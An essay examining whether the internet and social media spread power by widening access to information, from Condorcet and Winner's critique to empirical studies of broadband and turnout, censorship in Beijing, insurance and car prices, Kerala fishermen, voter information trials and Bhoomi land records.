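# Did the internet and social media spread power by widening access to information?

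## The claim that access to information spreads power

The general public began using the internet, which links computer networks around the world, in the 1990s. Social media services, on which ordinary users publish to one another, followed in the 2000s. Together they cut the cost of finding and publishing information to almost nothing. Many people expected this to weaken governments, newspapers, professions and large firms, whose power seemed to depend partly on knowing or being able to say things that others could not.

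The strong form of that expectation, the democratisation hypothesis, is that wider access to information by itself reduces authority and evens out power, whether or not people also have schools, courts and competitive elections. Hardly anyone denies that information helps people who do have them. In *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1984) attacked the hypothesis, which he summarised as "information = knowledge = power = democracy".

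### From the printing press to the network

In the 1790s, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet argued that the printing press spreads power by widening access to information, in *The Print Revolution*, a chapter from his history of human progress. He reasoned that printing multiplies copies cheaply, so readers can choose books for themselves, and that easy access to books makes more people want to learn to read. Scattered people can then read the same argument at almost the same moment and form a public opinion, which he called a tribunal "independent of all human power". He thought censorship would fail because one free press anywhere on earth is enough to preserve a truth. He also thought that priests and kings would have suppressed printing from the start had they understood it.

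This argument assumes that truth has the advantage in print. It also fits poorly with Condorcet's own account of the Reformation a few pages later. In that account, Luther's books reached every village in Germany, and several kings supported Rome because they guessed that people who questioned popes would soon question princes.

People who worked on the networks brought computers into the argument. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist turned computer scientist, had run the American defence programme that paid for much early work on interactive computing. Technology Liberation Front's *Government Transparency as the Object of Computing* (2010) reprints a passage in which Katie Hafner and Matthew Lyon describe his vision of home consoles and television sets joined in one huge network, with most citizens following government and taking part in it. Winner quotes Licklider's line that politics "would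 essentially be a giant teleconference". Licklider did not expect this to happen unaided. Plurality's *The Lost Dao* quotes his 1980 demand that decisions about computer technology should give the public the means to take part in them.

Licklider had proposed a "Multinet", a government-organised network for communication, computing and records. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought this too trusting. In *Comments on Licklider's paper* (1976), he objected that influencing law is "a major means of struggle for group advantage", so nobody should expect a government network to serve everyone impartially. He wanted every document that the Freedom of Information Act makes public to be stored in computer files that anyone could reach by telephone. In the longer term, he wanted each rule-making body to run a program that answered questions about its rules,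 so that anyone treated unjustly by a rule could always reach an official with the power to make an exception. This goes beyond the democratisation hypothesis because it gives citizens access to someone who can change a decision, as well as to information.

*The Network Nation* (1978), by the sociologist Starr Roxanne Hiltz and the computer scientist Murray Turoff, was the fullest of the early forecasts. The first of its predictions listed in *The Network Nation Revisited* was that computer conferencing would be prominent in most organisations by the mid-1980s. Hiltz and Turoff also predicted that disadvantaged groups would gain the skills and social ties they lacked. In a later forecast, collected by Elon University, they argued that electronic marketplaces would let buyers search for the advertisements they wanted. They expected that small sellers could then do without large marketing budgets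 and that wealth would stop concentrating in a few big organisations.

Hiltz and Turoff attached conditions that their admirers tended to forget. In passages collected by Elon University, they called equal access to network capacity, regardless of money, the serious issue for society, and complained that online services gave individual users no way to sell a single poem or recipe at a price they chose. Although distribution had become cheap, the service providers' terms still kept individuals from selling their work this way.

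John Perry Barlow (1996) made the claim without conditions in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, was responding to a new American law that restricted indecent speech online. He told governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather", arguing that anything the mind creates can now travel everywhere at no cost and that people online have no bodies there for a government to coerce. He undermines the second reason a few lines later by granting that users still consent to "your rule over our bodies", since a government that can arrest people for what they do online has most of the power it needs to control them there.

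By the 1990s, many people hoped the internet would spread power by widening access to information. In *Can the internet be designed to protect democracy and human rights?*, Hawes, Meylan-Stevenson and Ryan (2024) recall that people expected better-informed voters, cheaper campaigns that would help new parties, and governments unable to hide their failures. The hope returned with each new service, and The Hedgehog Review's *Can We Salvage Digital Democracy* traces it from the virtual communities of the 1980s to the blogs and the "participatory web" of the early 2000s. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler gave it a careful academic defence in 2006. Around 2010 the political scientist Larry Diamond and others wrote of "liberation technology", meaning phones and networks that help citizens expose abuses and organise against autocrats, while the writer Evgeny Morozov warned that autocrats could use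 them too.

### Winner's four assumptions

Winner was writing before most people had seen a network, and his target was the home computer. He coined "mythinformation" for the conviction that spreading computers and electronic information will automatically make a better world. Behind it he found four assumptions:

1. People are short of information.
2. Information is knowledge.
3. Knowledge is power.
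4. More access to information strengthens democracy and equalises social power.

He answered the first two by arguing that enthusiasts confuse a supply of information with the educated ability to use it. The US Army was turning away recruits who could not read its manuals, even though they had lived among schools, newspapers and television all their lives. Building libraries where there were none would do little to cure ignorance without teaching. This argument is hard to dispute as a point about literacy, but it is weaker as a general denial that information was scarce. In 1984 an ordinary person could not easily find out the status of a bill in Congress or the text of a court decision, which is why McCarthy had wanted both available over the telephone line.

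Winner partly accepted the third assumption, that knowledge is power. A citrus farmer who knows that frost is coming can protect the crop. But social power involves other people, who can respond and have aims and resources of their own, so knowledge may bring only "an enlightened impotence". Winner compared enthusiasts who called the cheap computer an equaliser with revolutionaries who thought it enough to hand out guns. The Paris Commune of 1871 had plenty of guns, but a larger and better-equipped army crushed it. He wrote that a personal computer no more makes its owner a match for the National Security Agency than a hang glider makes its owner a match for the US Air Force.

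The analogy fits contests, where only relative strength counts. It does not apply to much of what people look up, such as a recipe, a train time or the symptoms of measles, because these searches involve no opponent.

In answer to the fourth assumption, Winner argued that democracy rests first on the recognition that people are able to govern themselves and have a right to do so, and only secondarily on information. Few citizens may take part because they have too few ways to influence policy or because the choices are dull, and better computer terminals would fix neither problem. He added that American turnout had fallen while television replaced neighbourhood politics, and suggested that following the news lets people feel involved without acting. He offered no test of this, and two trends occurring together are weak evidence that one caused the other.

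He forecast that large transnational corporations would gain most, because they were best placed to exploit every improvement in efficiency and control, followed by public bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and the military. He foresaw "an increase in power by those who already have a great deal of power". He also noticed that people who bank, shop and write letters electronically leave records that organisations can match and search. But he thought a society could use computers to share power if it made a deliberate effort, and he objected to the belief that no such effort was needed.

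### What computers did in city halls

Winner cited *Computers and Politics* (1982) as evidence. In it, James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer examined how computers affected the balance of power among politicians, administrators, finance experts and planners in American local government. According to Agre's summary in *Real-Time Politics* (2002), they combined surveys with fieldwork and found that local politics shaped the computers, which then left the existing distribution of power in place. They named this pattern "reinforcement politics" and called computing a "conservative technology". As a remedy, they proposed giving the public more say in how governments used computers.

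Two of the four, Kraemer and Dutton, had already published detailed figures in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform* (1979). They studied 42 American cities with more than 50,000 people, using questionnaires and field visits from 1976. They compared five predictions about whom computers would favour: professional managers, technical experts, elected politicians, all of these together, or whoever was already in charge. Investigators, normally two to a city, judged whether each kind of official had gained or lost influence.

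Computing had changed the influence of at least one group in about 80% of the cities. Planners and top managers each gained influence in roughly 27%. City councils were the exception, gaining in 5% and losing in 20%. The pattern fitted the last of the five predictions best, with mayors tending to gain where they were strong and appointed managers where they ran the city. The shifts were small, partly because officials made little use of the computers. Any given kind of official generally used the computerised data banks in only about a tenth of the cities.

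This supports Winner less than he implied. Kraemer and Dutton observed each city at one point in time, so they had to reconstruct a change from interviews. More seriously, they compared officials with other officials, and said themselves that the work was only suggestive about government's influence over the public. The computers belonged to the city and citizens had been given no access, so the study could not show that access fails to help them. It is good evidence for a narrower claim, that an organisation that buys a flexible technology will fit it to its leaders' purposes. The councils' losses do bear on democracy, because councils are elected.

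A companion study, Kling and Kraemer's *The Political Character of Computing Developments* (1981), looked at what more than 700 city and county governments had bought computers to do. Finance and policing came first, and the systems did more to improve administrators' efficiency and control than to widen citizens' choices. Kling and Kraemer added that many citizens want efficient services and law enforcement, so the spending was not simply against their interests.

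Agre concluded from this research that the internet amplifies forces already at work in an institution, because people take up a technology to pursue goals they already have. Some of those forces pull against each other, so on this view the reinforcement finding describes only one possible result. The internet helps both challengers and incumbents (those who already hold office or a market position), and no one can tell from the technology alone which will gain more.

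Winner (2005), in *Technological Euphoria and Contemporary Citizenship*, returned to the question two decades after his forecast and found that little had changed. Turnout in American elections was still usually half or less. His most telling example was redistricting. Parties drew district boundaries using software that could predict how people would vote down to a particular street intersection, until fewer than 40 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives were competitive. Software was not the only cause, because voters of each party also tend to live near one another. Even so, the information that mattered in redistricting was about voters and held by the parties, a situation the optimists had mostly overlooked.

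### Four things that "power" can mean

The word "power" in Winner's formula is ambiguous, because both he and the optimists used it to mean several different things. Agre warned that the internet's equal treatment of every connected machine implies little about economic or political power, which depends on established names, economies of scale and relationships built over time. Four terms distinguish the main senses.

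- Capability is what a person is able to do, whatever others can do. The citrus farmer with a frost forecast has more of it.
- Bargaining power is how much a person can obtain from another party whose interests differ.
- Control is the ability to set what other people see, or the terms on which they act. The online services that gave Hiltz and Turoff's poet no way to sell a poem had control.
- Authority is being believed or obeyed because of one's position or recognised expertise. Condorcet's priests had it, and he expected the press to take it from them.

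Authority and control can change separately. For example, a government can lose its authority because nobody believes it any longer, but still control what its citizens can publish.

### A tenant and a letting company

An invented case shows how far power can diverge from access to information. A letting company owns several thousand flats in a town where similar flats go for £1,000 a month. One tenant has lived in hers for six years. Moving would cost her £1,200, or £100 a month over a year, so she would stay at any rent below £1,100. Replacing her would also cost the company £1,200, in empty weeks and fees, so it would rather keep her at any rent above £900. The two sides have the £200 between those limits to divide, and a rent of £1,000 splits it evenly.

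At first the company cannot tell her apart from a neighbour who could move at no cost and would leave over any increase. Suppose half its tenants are like her and half are like the neighbour. If the company raised every rent to £1,080, it would gain £80 a month from each tenant who stayed and lose £100 a month for each who left, an average loss of £10 a month per flat. So it does not raise rents.

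Now both sides get better information. The tenant goes online and learns the going rate, how much notice the company must give her and how to contest an eviction. Knowing the going rate protects her a little. If she had believed that similar flats cost £1,050, the company could have raised her rent to £1,150. The company, meanwhile, compares her with thousands of past tenants and finds that people who have stayed six years almost never leave over a moderate rise. It offers her £1,080 and keeps the neighbour's rent at £1,000. She knows that this is £80 above the market, but she signs because leaving would cost her £100 a month.

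The tenant's share of the £200 has dropped from £100 to £20. Everything she read was true and some of it was useful, but she lost bargaining power even as her capability rose. The company has probably lost some authority, since she no longer takes the agent's word for what is normal, but its control over the terms of the lease has not changed. This would look like a success in a survey that asked tenants how well informed they felt. To keep the £80 she lost, she would have needed something that changed the consequences of refusing, such as a cheaper move or a legal limit on the increase.

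### Telling a reversal from a disappointment

Comparing tenants who look things up with tenants who do not would show little about the effect of information, because the two groups differ in other ways. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign the information or technology by lot, so the groups are otherwise alike on average. In a natural experiment, chance or circumstance determines who gets it, as when a cable reaches one town years before the next for reasons unrelated to its politics. Researchers can then measure each step in turn (what people learned, what terms they obtained, how they voted) and see where the effect stops. Such comparisons can still miss effects on everybody at once. If the letting company repriced every flat in town, a trial that informed fifty tenants and left fifty alone would not detect the change.

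In a disappointment, the expected gain doesn't happen. Tenants look up the law but keep paying £1,000, or voters get the web but turnout stays the same. In a reversal, the people the technology was supposed to strengthen end up with less bargaining power, or under more control, than they would have been without it. The rent of £1,080 is a reversal, and so, on a small scale, is the city councils' loss of influence, if computers caused it. In an intermediate case, both sides gain but the stronger side gains more. The hypothesis fails here because power has not evened out, but nobody has lost anything yet. This becomes a reversal only if the stronger side uses its lead to take more from the weaker.

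## Whether available information makes people better informed

The democratisation hypothesis depends on people learning the information that the internet makes available. In the United States, cable television and then the web gave people access to far more political news. Yet average political knowledge hardly changed, as Markus Prior, a political scientist at Princeton, points out in *News vs. Entertainment* (2005). He argues that the gap between more and less informed people nevertheless widened.

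### How a gap can widen while everyone learns

The worry that more information can increase inequality is older than the internet. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis, that when the news carries more about a topic, better-educated people learn more about it than less-educated people do. They drew on studies of how news spreads, trends over time, a newspaper strike and a field experiment.

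Suppose a town plans to replace its water pipes, and there are 20 facts worth knowing about the plan. Before the local press covers it, a typical graduate knows four of them and a typical early school-leaver knows two. After six months of coverage, the graduate knows 14 and the school-leaver seven. The school-leaver can now follow a public meeting that would have baffled them before. But the gap has grown from two facts to seven, and a graduate who wants the digging done on another street is better prepared to argue for that.

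Whether this counts as more inequality depends partly on the measure. The graduate still knows twice as much as the school-leaver, so the ratio hasn't changed. The gap also may not last. If the coverage continues, the graduate will run out of new facts while the school-leaver keeps learning, and once they know 20 and 17 facts, the gap is only three. Tichenor and colleagues suggested that whether a gap closes may depend partly on the intensity of the publicity. A steady gap can also mean that nobody learned anything, as *Raising the floor or closing the gap?* notes.

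### When viewers can leave the news

Prior's explanation concerns taste more than education. In the 1960s and 1970s, the American television networks all showed news at the dinner hour and again late in the evening. Most people first decided to watch television and then picked the least objectionable programme. In one study from the early 1970s, 40% of respondents said they watched programmes because the set was already on that channel or because someone else wanted to see them. People with little interest in politics therefore saw the news anyway and remembered some of it.

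Cable and the web gave people who prefer entertainment something they liked better than news at every hour of the day, so they could stop watching news altogether. People who enjoy news could get more of it and learn more. On this account, television news narrows the knowledge gap among those who watch it, but extra channels widen the gap across the population because fewer people watch the news.

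Prior tested the idea with a survey of 2,358 American residents in early 2002, and interviewed 1,650 of them again in April 2003. Respondents ranked their favourites among ten kinds of programme, from sitcoms to music videos. Only 5% put news first, and half left it out of their top four but did not say they disliked it. Prior then looked at how much people knew about politics in the second interview, adjusting for what they had known in the first and for education, income and other differences.

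Among people with both cable and an internet connection on a home computer, those who ranked news first knew about 27% more than those who disliked it. How much people liked news made little difference to knowledge among those with neither. The difference in knowledge between the most and least educated respondents was about 9%.

The pattern for voting was similar. Among the 30% or so of respondents who ranked news in their top three, having cable and internet raised the estimated chance of voting in the 2002 congressional election from about 65% to 82%. Among the slightly more than half who were indifferent to news or disliked it, the chance fell from about 69% to 64%. These figures are evidence that new media made turnout more unequal, but not that new media lowered it overall, because the news fans' gains outweigh the other group's losses. The figures also rely on respondents' own reports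 of whether they voted.

The evidence is stronger for cable than for the internet. When Prior repeated the analysis on national election surveys from 1996 and 2000, cable again widened the knowledge gap between news fans and entertainment fans. Internet access did not, and the estimates suggested that it slightly narrowed the gap. Those surveys measured taste crudely, from whether people watched a few programmes such as *Jeopardy*, so they may have missed a real effect. People had also chosen whether to pay for cable or a connection, and a survey can adjust only for the differences it records. Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen, in *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, call the claim that choice widens knowledge gaps "often-stated, but disputed".

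### Broadband and turnout in Germany and Britain

Richer and more educated people tend both to get broadband early and to vote, so a simple comparison of connected and unconnected places makes the internet look better for turnout than it is. Falck, Gold and Heblich (2014), in *E-lections*, avoided this problem by using an accidental feature of the West German telephone network.

Early broadband there ran over the copper wire between a house and its local exchange, and the signal became too weak if the wire was longer than about 4,200 metres. Engineers had put the exchanges wherever they could get a plot or a building in the 1960s, because the length of the wire didn't affect telephone calls. Replacing the copper with fibre cost about €80,000 per kilometre. Some villages were therefore too far from their exchange to get early broadband, for reasons unrelated to their politics.

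Falck and colleagues studied 3,333 small West German municipalities without an exchange of their own, comparing those that relied on the same exchange. They measured how turnout changed between the elections of 1995–99, before broadband, and those of 2004–08. Going from no broadband availability to full availability lowered turnout by about 3.6 percentage points. By this estimate, broadband explains more than a third of the 7.5-point fall in turnout in these municipalities. During the 1990s, turnout had followed much the same course on both sides of the 4,200-metre limit, which makes it more likely that broadband caused the later difference.

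The evidence from East Germany relies on a different accident, in which the state telephone company laid an advanced fibre system in some areas after reunification that proved incompatible with the broadband standard that was later adopted. There was no clear effect on turnout in the East, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the one in the West.

Falck and colleagues' explanation for the western result resembles Prior's. Television was the main source of national political news, and a household survey showed that people with broadband watched less of it. They also spent about 80 minutes more on entertainment on Sundays. Turnout fell clearly in federal and state elections but not in local ones. People relied more on local newspapers for local elections, and newspaper circulation did not fall. But both survey findings are statistically weak. Germans also vote on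 Sundays, so, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, the internet may have distracted people on polling day, regardless of what they knew.

*Internet and Politics* (Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti, 2019) uses rainfall to estimate how broadband affected turnout in English local elections from 2006 to 2010. Rain gets into underground cables and causes faults, and fewer households subscribe where the service is unreliable. The paper compares wards (the small districts that elect councillors) within the same local authority that had different amounts of rain the year before, and controls separately for rain on polling day. Each extra percentage point of households with broadband lowered turnout by about 0.21 percentage points, from an average of 43%.

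The fall was larger in wards with fewer graduates (about 0.31 points) and in wards with younger residents. In better-educated and older wards, Gavazza and colleagues could not distinguish the effect from zero. This fits the idea that access helps people least when they have little to begin with, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant by the usual standard. The comparison is also between wards rather than individuals, and even wards with few graduates have some.

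The British result calls for more caution than the German one for two reasons. First, it implies that going from no broadband to universal broadband would lower turnout by about 21 points, roughly six times the German figure. The British study counted subscriptions while the German one counted availability, which may explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it. Second, Gavazza and colleagues ran a check that paired elections from 1996 to 2000 with rainfall and broadband use nine years later. Future broadband cannot have affected those elections, so the estimate should have been close to zero. Instead, it was about 70% as large as the main estimate, though too imprecise to rule out zero. The check therefore gives little reassurance that rain affected turnout only through broadband.

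Broadband does not lower turnout everywhere. Trento, a province in northern Italy, installed faster broadband in its rural municipalities in stages, and *Internet and Voting in the Web 2.0 Era* reports that its availability raised turnout in national elections. Gavazza and colleagues cite research on Italy as a whole that found turnout fell at first and other kinds of political participation grew later. The German study covers years when the web was mostly linked pages and social media played little part in German campaigns, so the effect may depend on what people find online.

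Both Falck and colleagues and Gavazza and colleagues inferred a loss of political information from falling turnout and changing media habits. Neither group tested what voters knew. Turnout is an indirect measure, because how much people know doesn't determine whether they vote.

### Uncensored internet in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this more directly by assigning access at random and then measuring what people knew. From 2015 to 2017, they studied about 1,800 university students in Beijing, where the state blocks many foreign news sites. Some students already paid for software to get around the blocking. Chen and Yang randomly chose 963 of the others to receive 18 months of free access through a fast commercial service that normally cost $25 a month.

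They gave 313 of these students only access, and added four months of encouragement for the other 650. In the first two months, the encouraged students received newsletters about which foreign news sites existed and how differently those sites reported sensitive events. In the next two, they could take four quizzes, each with a $2.50 reward for a correct answer, and could find the answers on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition.

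Access alone did almost nothing for political knowledge, because the students did not use it to read the news. Nearly half never used the software, and almost none of the others spent any time on the blocked news sites. Cost and difficulty are unlikely to explain this, since the service was free and took less than a minute to set up.

The encouraged students read more foreign news and kept reading it after the payments stopped. They learned more about events that the domestic media censored, became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy and more sceptical of the government, and were more likely to plan to study abroad. They were no more likely to engage directly with the regime, for example by protesting. Chen and Yang ranked all the students on these outcomes combined, and the typical student with access and encouragement moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. When the free subscription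 ended, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep it.

Chen and Yang doubt that fear kept the others away, because a prize of $2.50 would hardly overcome a serious fear of punishment, and the students kept reading without it. They also found that most participants had used the software to view pornography at least once, despite knowing that the service kept logs. That is weaker evidence, since people may worry more about being caught with political material. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated the value of news they had never read, and Yang told the American Economic Association that people need to be told where to look.

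Information might still spread from a few readers to everyone else. Chen and Yang tested this by varying how many students in each dormitory room received the treatment. If one student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. They calculated that this spread was too limited to inform the student population, given how few students had uncensored access before the experiment. In their model, extending free access to many more students would not change the result, but giving every student both access and encouragement would eventually inform all of them.

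This experiment is about as direct a test of the democratisation hypothesis as there is, and it contradicts the hypothesis at its first step, that wider access makes people better informed. The participants were young, educated and able to use the technology, but they learned almost nothing about politics from wider access alone. The results also contradict the pessimistic view that people do not want to know, because a small, temporary encouragement had lasting effects.

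### Unequal use among people already online

Researchers use the term "second-level digital divide" for differences in skill and use among people who already have a connection. Winner's example of the army recruits was about skill, but Prior considers motivation more important. He predicted that, as connections became cheap, differences in taste would matter more than differences in income and education, and he called the resulting inequality voluntary.

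Evidence from Britain suggests that people's taste for news is hard to separate from their education. The share of households with broadband rose from 6% in 2003 to 74% in 2011. As it spread, Gavazza and colleagues found, less-educated and younger people were less likely than others to use the internet for news. Even when everyone has access, then, less-educated people may still use the internet less for news.

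The Beijing results also raise doubts about calling it "voluntary" when people ignore the news. The students who ignored foreign news were choosing freely in one sense, but some chose differently once they had tried it. Many of Prior's entertainment fans had already sat through years of evening news, and they stopped watching as soon as they could. A few weeks of paid quizzes might therefore do less for them than for students who had never seen an uncensored newspaper.

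The optimists have a stronger case where a new medium adds to poor sources instead of displacing good ones. The encouraged students in Beijing gained knowledge that the domestic press would not have given them. In a draft from January 2018, Chen and Yang reported that the effects were largest among students with few other sources of uncensored information, such as those from disadvantaged backgrounds. If so, access with encouragement would have narrowed the knowledge gap between students. This claim deserves less weight than the main findings because the introduction to their September draft omits it. Older media also had mixed effects. Gavazza and colleagues cite studies in which radio raised political participation in the United States and television lowered it.

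Nearly all of this evidence concerns political news, which is a hard test of whether available information makes people better informed, because learning it brings little personal reward. A voter who studies the council's budget still has only one vote among thousands. Someone who looks up the going price of a used car has much more reason to do so, because they can benefit the same day.

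## When better information gives people bargaining power

Knowing the going price helps a buyer only if someone else will sell at that price. Suppose a shop across town sells a pair of boots for £80, and getting there costs a buyer £15 in time and fares. The high street shop can charge up to £95 for the same boots before the trip becomes worthwhile. If a website cuts the cost of finding and using the other shop to £2, the most the high street shop can charge falls to £82. The buyer can save up to £13 while still buying on the high street, because the shop has to compete with the other seller. The website gives the buyer no such bargaining power if no other shop sells the boots.

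Buyers who compare prices can also protect buyers who don't. Say the boots cost the high-street shop £60, and 100 people want a pair. Some of them check prices online and won't pay more than £80, while the rest would pay £95. If only ten people check, the shop makes more by charging £95 and losing those ten sales, because 90 sales at a profit of £35 each make £3,150, while selling to all 100 at £80 would make £2,000. Once 43 people check, £80 becomes the more profitable price, and the other 57 get it without having looked. But this protection depends on the shop charging everyone the same. If it could tell who had checked, it would charge the others £95, much as the letting company in the earlier example singled out the tenant who would stay.

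### Insurance, cars and sardines

American term life insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, closely resembled the boots example. By 1996, several websites let people enter their age, sex and medical details and see quotes from many insurers at once, which previously only brokers could do. Brown and Goolsbee (2000), in *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, tested whether this lowered prices, using data on almost 11,000 policies sold between 1992 and 1997. The records didn't show which customers had been online, so Brown and Goolsbee estimated the likelihood from customers' age, state, occupation and income, using a separate survey of nearly 100,000 people.

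The price of an identical term policy was 6.8% below its 1992 level by 1995 and about 27% below it by 1997. The fall was 32% in the three states with the most internet use and 13% in the four with the least. Brown and Goolsbee estimated that the internet lowered prices by 8 to 15%, saving customers at least $115 million a year.

The comparison websites left out whole life insurance, which combines cover with savings and is harder to compare. Its price had followed the price of term insurance almost exactly until 1995, then stopped falling. If longer lives explained the fall in term prices, whole life insurance should have become cheaper too. Internet use also had no effect on term prices before the comparison sites opened.

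This is strong evidence about bargaining power because so little else changed. Customers still almost always bought from the insurers offline, and Brown and Goolsbee treated what customers gained as a direct loss to the companies. But their data didn't identify the insurers, so they couldn't rule out that people had moved to cheaper companies with worse service. The result also may not carry over to other products. Earlier studies of books, CDs and cars had found online prices only modestly lower than those in shops, or even higher.

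The gains also spread unevenly at first. Prices within a demographic group became more varied until about 5% of its members had researched insurance online, and then converged. The theory predicts this pattern if the first few people to compare prices get a bargain while sellers still charge everyone else the old price.

Better information evens out power only if the people who usually get the worst terms gain the most. *Consumer Information and Discrimination* (Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso, 2003) found some evidence of this in American car sales. African-American and Hispanic buyers who bought offline paid about 2% more than other offline buyers, or $500 on a $25,000 car. Income, education, search costs and other observable differences accounted for 65% of this premium. Minority buyers who bought online paid nearly the same as white buyers.

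Buyers' access to information may not explain all of their gain, because people choose whether to buy online, and those who do may bargain harder anyway. Some of the gain may also have come from dealers knowing less about buyers, since asking for a quote online can hide things a salesperson would notice in person.

The best-known study of information and markets looked at sardine sales in the Indian state of Kerala. On the morning of 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen at Badagara, a beach market, found no buyers left and dumped their catch in the sea. At two other markets within fifteen kilometres, sardines were selling for nearly 10 rupees a kilogram and 27 buyers left without enough fish. The fishermen who landed at Badagara gave up as much as 3,400 rupees per boat, then about $94. Fishermen could not find out prices while at sea, and they usually had time to visit only one market a day.

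For *The Digital Provide*, Jensen (2007) surveyed 300 fishing units (a boat, or several boats working one net) every week from 1996 to 2001. Mobile phone coverage reached three stretches of the coast at different times, so he could compare places that had just received it with places still waiting. Before coverage arrived, fishermen sold only in their local market. Afterwards, 30 to 40% of them sold elsewhere on a typical day. The gap between the highest and lowest price along each stretch of coast fell from about 8 rupees a kilogram to between 1.8 and 2.6. Before phones, 5 to 8% of boats failed to sell their catch on an average day, and afterwards none did. Fishermen's profits rose by 8% on average, and consumers paid 4% less.

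Both sides could gain because fish that used to go to waste now reached somebody who wanted it. Much of the benefit was a gain in capability, since each beach already had many competing buyers and fishermen could now find out by phone which beach was short of fish. Fishermen also gained some bargaining power because they typically called several buyers before settling on a price, in effect auctioning their catch while still at sea.

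Jensen reported that nothing obliged fishermen to sell to a particular buyer. Srinivasan and Burrell (2015), in *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, disagreed after three months of fieldwork in the same region in 2012, including 80 interviews. They found that some boats had to sell to whoever had lent them money, and that buyers sometimes colluded to push prices down. Jensen may still have been right about conditions eleven years earlier, and Srinivasan and Burrell accepted his finding that phones had made prices converge. More importantly, they explained why fishermen were free to act on a price they heard over the phone.

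Kerala's fishermen were not always free to choose their buyers. Financiers used to lend money to boat owners and then buy the catch at a price the financiers set. Fishermen who sold elsewhere risked violence. From the 1980s, fishing cooperatives offered their own loans and hired auctioneers to get fishermen a better price.

By 2012, every boat carried a phone, but the owners of the largest boats could do more with it. These boats used huge encircling nets and cost 6 to 7.5 million rupees (more than $100,000) to equip. Their owners borrowed from investors at several landing sites so that they had someone to auction their fish wherever they landed. Smaller boats usually had one main investor and too little fish to justify a longer trip. One owner of a smaller boat had sold away from home only five or six times in the past year, and only because he had been fishing nearby. Still, Jensen found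 that even small boats without phones had fewer unsold catches, because the bigger boats took their fish elsewhere when the local market was full.

### Informed voters and open land records

Voters often know little about the politicians they are choosing between, so charities and foreign donors pay for campaigns to inform them. In *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) tested such campaigns in coordinated randomised trials called Metaketa I. They agreed on the analysis in advance and promised to publish whatever they found. Six of the seven planned trials went ahead, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico.

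In the two months before an election, the researchers gave voters facts about their current politicians by flyer, text message or video. In Benin, for example, voters learned how active their representative was in the national assembly compared with others, and in Brazil they learned whether an auditor had rejected the mayor's accounts. Much of this was probably news to them, because voters' earlier beliefs about their politicians were almost unrelated to how those politicians had performed.

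The information made no detectable difference to how people voted. Across 24,007 observations, support for the incumbent rose by an estimated 0.6 percentage points when the facts were better than voters had expected and by 0.4 points when they were worse, but neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The information also had no overall effect on turnout. The trials had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about five percentage points in the vote, so they could have missed a smaller one. The margin of error for bad news includes a loss of nearly three points, which would decide a close race.

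No voter can remove a mayor alone, and the campaigns reached people privately, so nobody could be sure their neighbours knew about a failed audit. But this doesn't explain why people didn't change their own votes, which they could have done without giving anything up. They may have doubted the information, cared more about something else or thought the other candidates were no better. Dunning and colleagues found hints that campaigns could work under some conditions, but only in exploratory and subgroup analyses, which are more likely to turn up patterns by chance.

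Public records can also strengthen people who are already well placed. In 2000, the Indian state of Karnataka launched Bhoomi, a programme that computerised 20 million land records belonging to 6.7 million farmers. About 9,000 village accountants had previously kept these records by hand. Chawla, then the state's secretary for e-governance, argued in *Bhoomi* that open records would let citizens challenge arbitrary decisions and that automation would leave junior officials less discretion.

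In *Bhoomi* (2007), Benjamin, Bhuvaneswari and colleagues questioned this account, arguing that digitisation had to be understood as part of a contest over land. Better-placed actors in Bangalore's land market could exploit the new records. In later work described in LSE's *Property and politics in globalising Bangalore* (2013), two of the same researchers argued that people used the digitisation programmes to reshape power in a struggle over property.

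The way officials and contractors built the database helps explain how this could happen. Technologists struggled to fit many different landholding arrangements into one standard format. According to LSE (2012), copying the manual records was slow and contentious and introduced errors, and farmers, brokers and village council members repeatedly raised the problem of getting mistakes corrected. The database could leave out a family whose claim rests on local custom, while a developer with lawyers could search it for land with weak claims. *The Rhetoric and Reality of Transparency* similarly warns that opening up land information may make it harder for weaker groups to defend their claims.

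The evidence for harm comes mainly from interviews and case studies, which cannot show how many people lost land because of the programme. Bhoomi has also brought benefits. Sukumaran (2025), in *The Ground Reality*, reports that 67% of a year's updates to the state's land records now happen automatically. Automatic updates give officials fewer chances to demand bribes, and they help farmers whose titles nobody disputes. But they don't help much in a dispute, where the outcome can depend on who has the money and contacts to get a record changed.

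### When sellers get better information too

In the insurance study, sellers had no comparable new tool, and in the sardine study, buyers and sellers had the same phones. Sellers with pricing software, by contrast, can track the market and adjust their prices automatically.

Such software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effect on stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available. A station might also have adopted the software because its local market was already changing, so they relied on adoption decisions by the brand's headquarters,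 which are less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

In a 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues estimated that the software raised margins by 9% at stations with local competitors but had no effect at those without any. In markets with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. Pump prices rose by a smaller percentage, because the margin is only part of the price.

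The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Competition could weaken this way without any agreement between the owners. A station profits from undercutting a rival only until the rival cuts its price too, and when both use software that reacts quickly, the station has little time to win customers.

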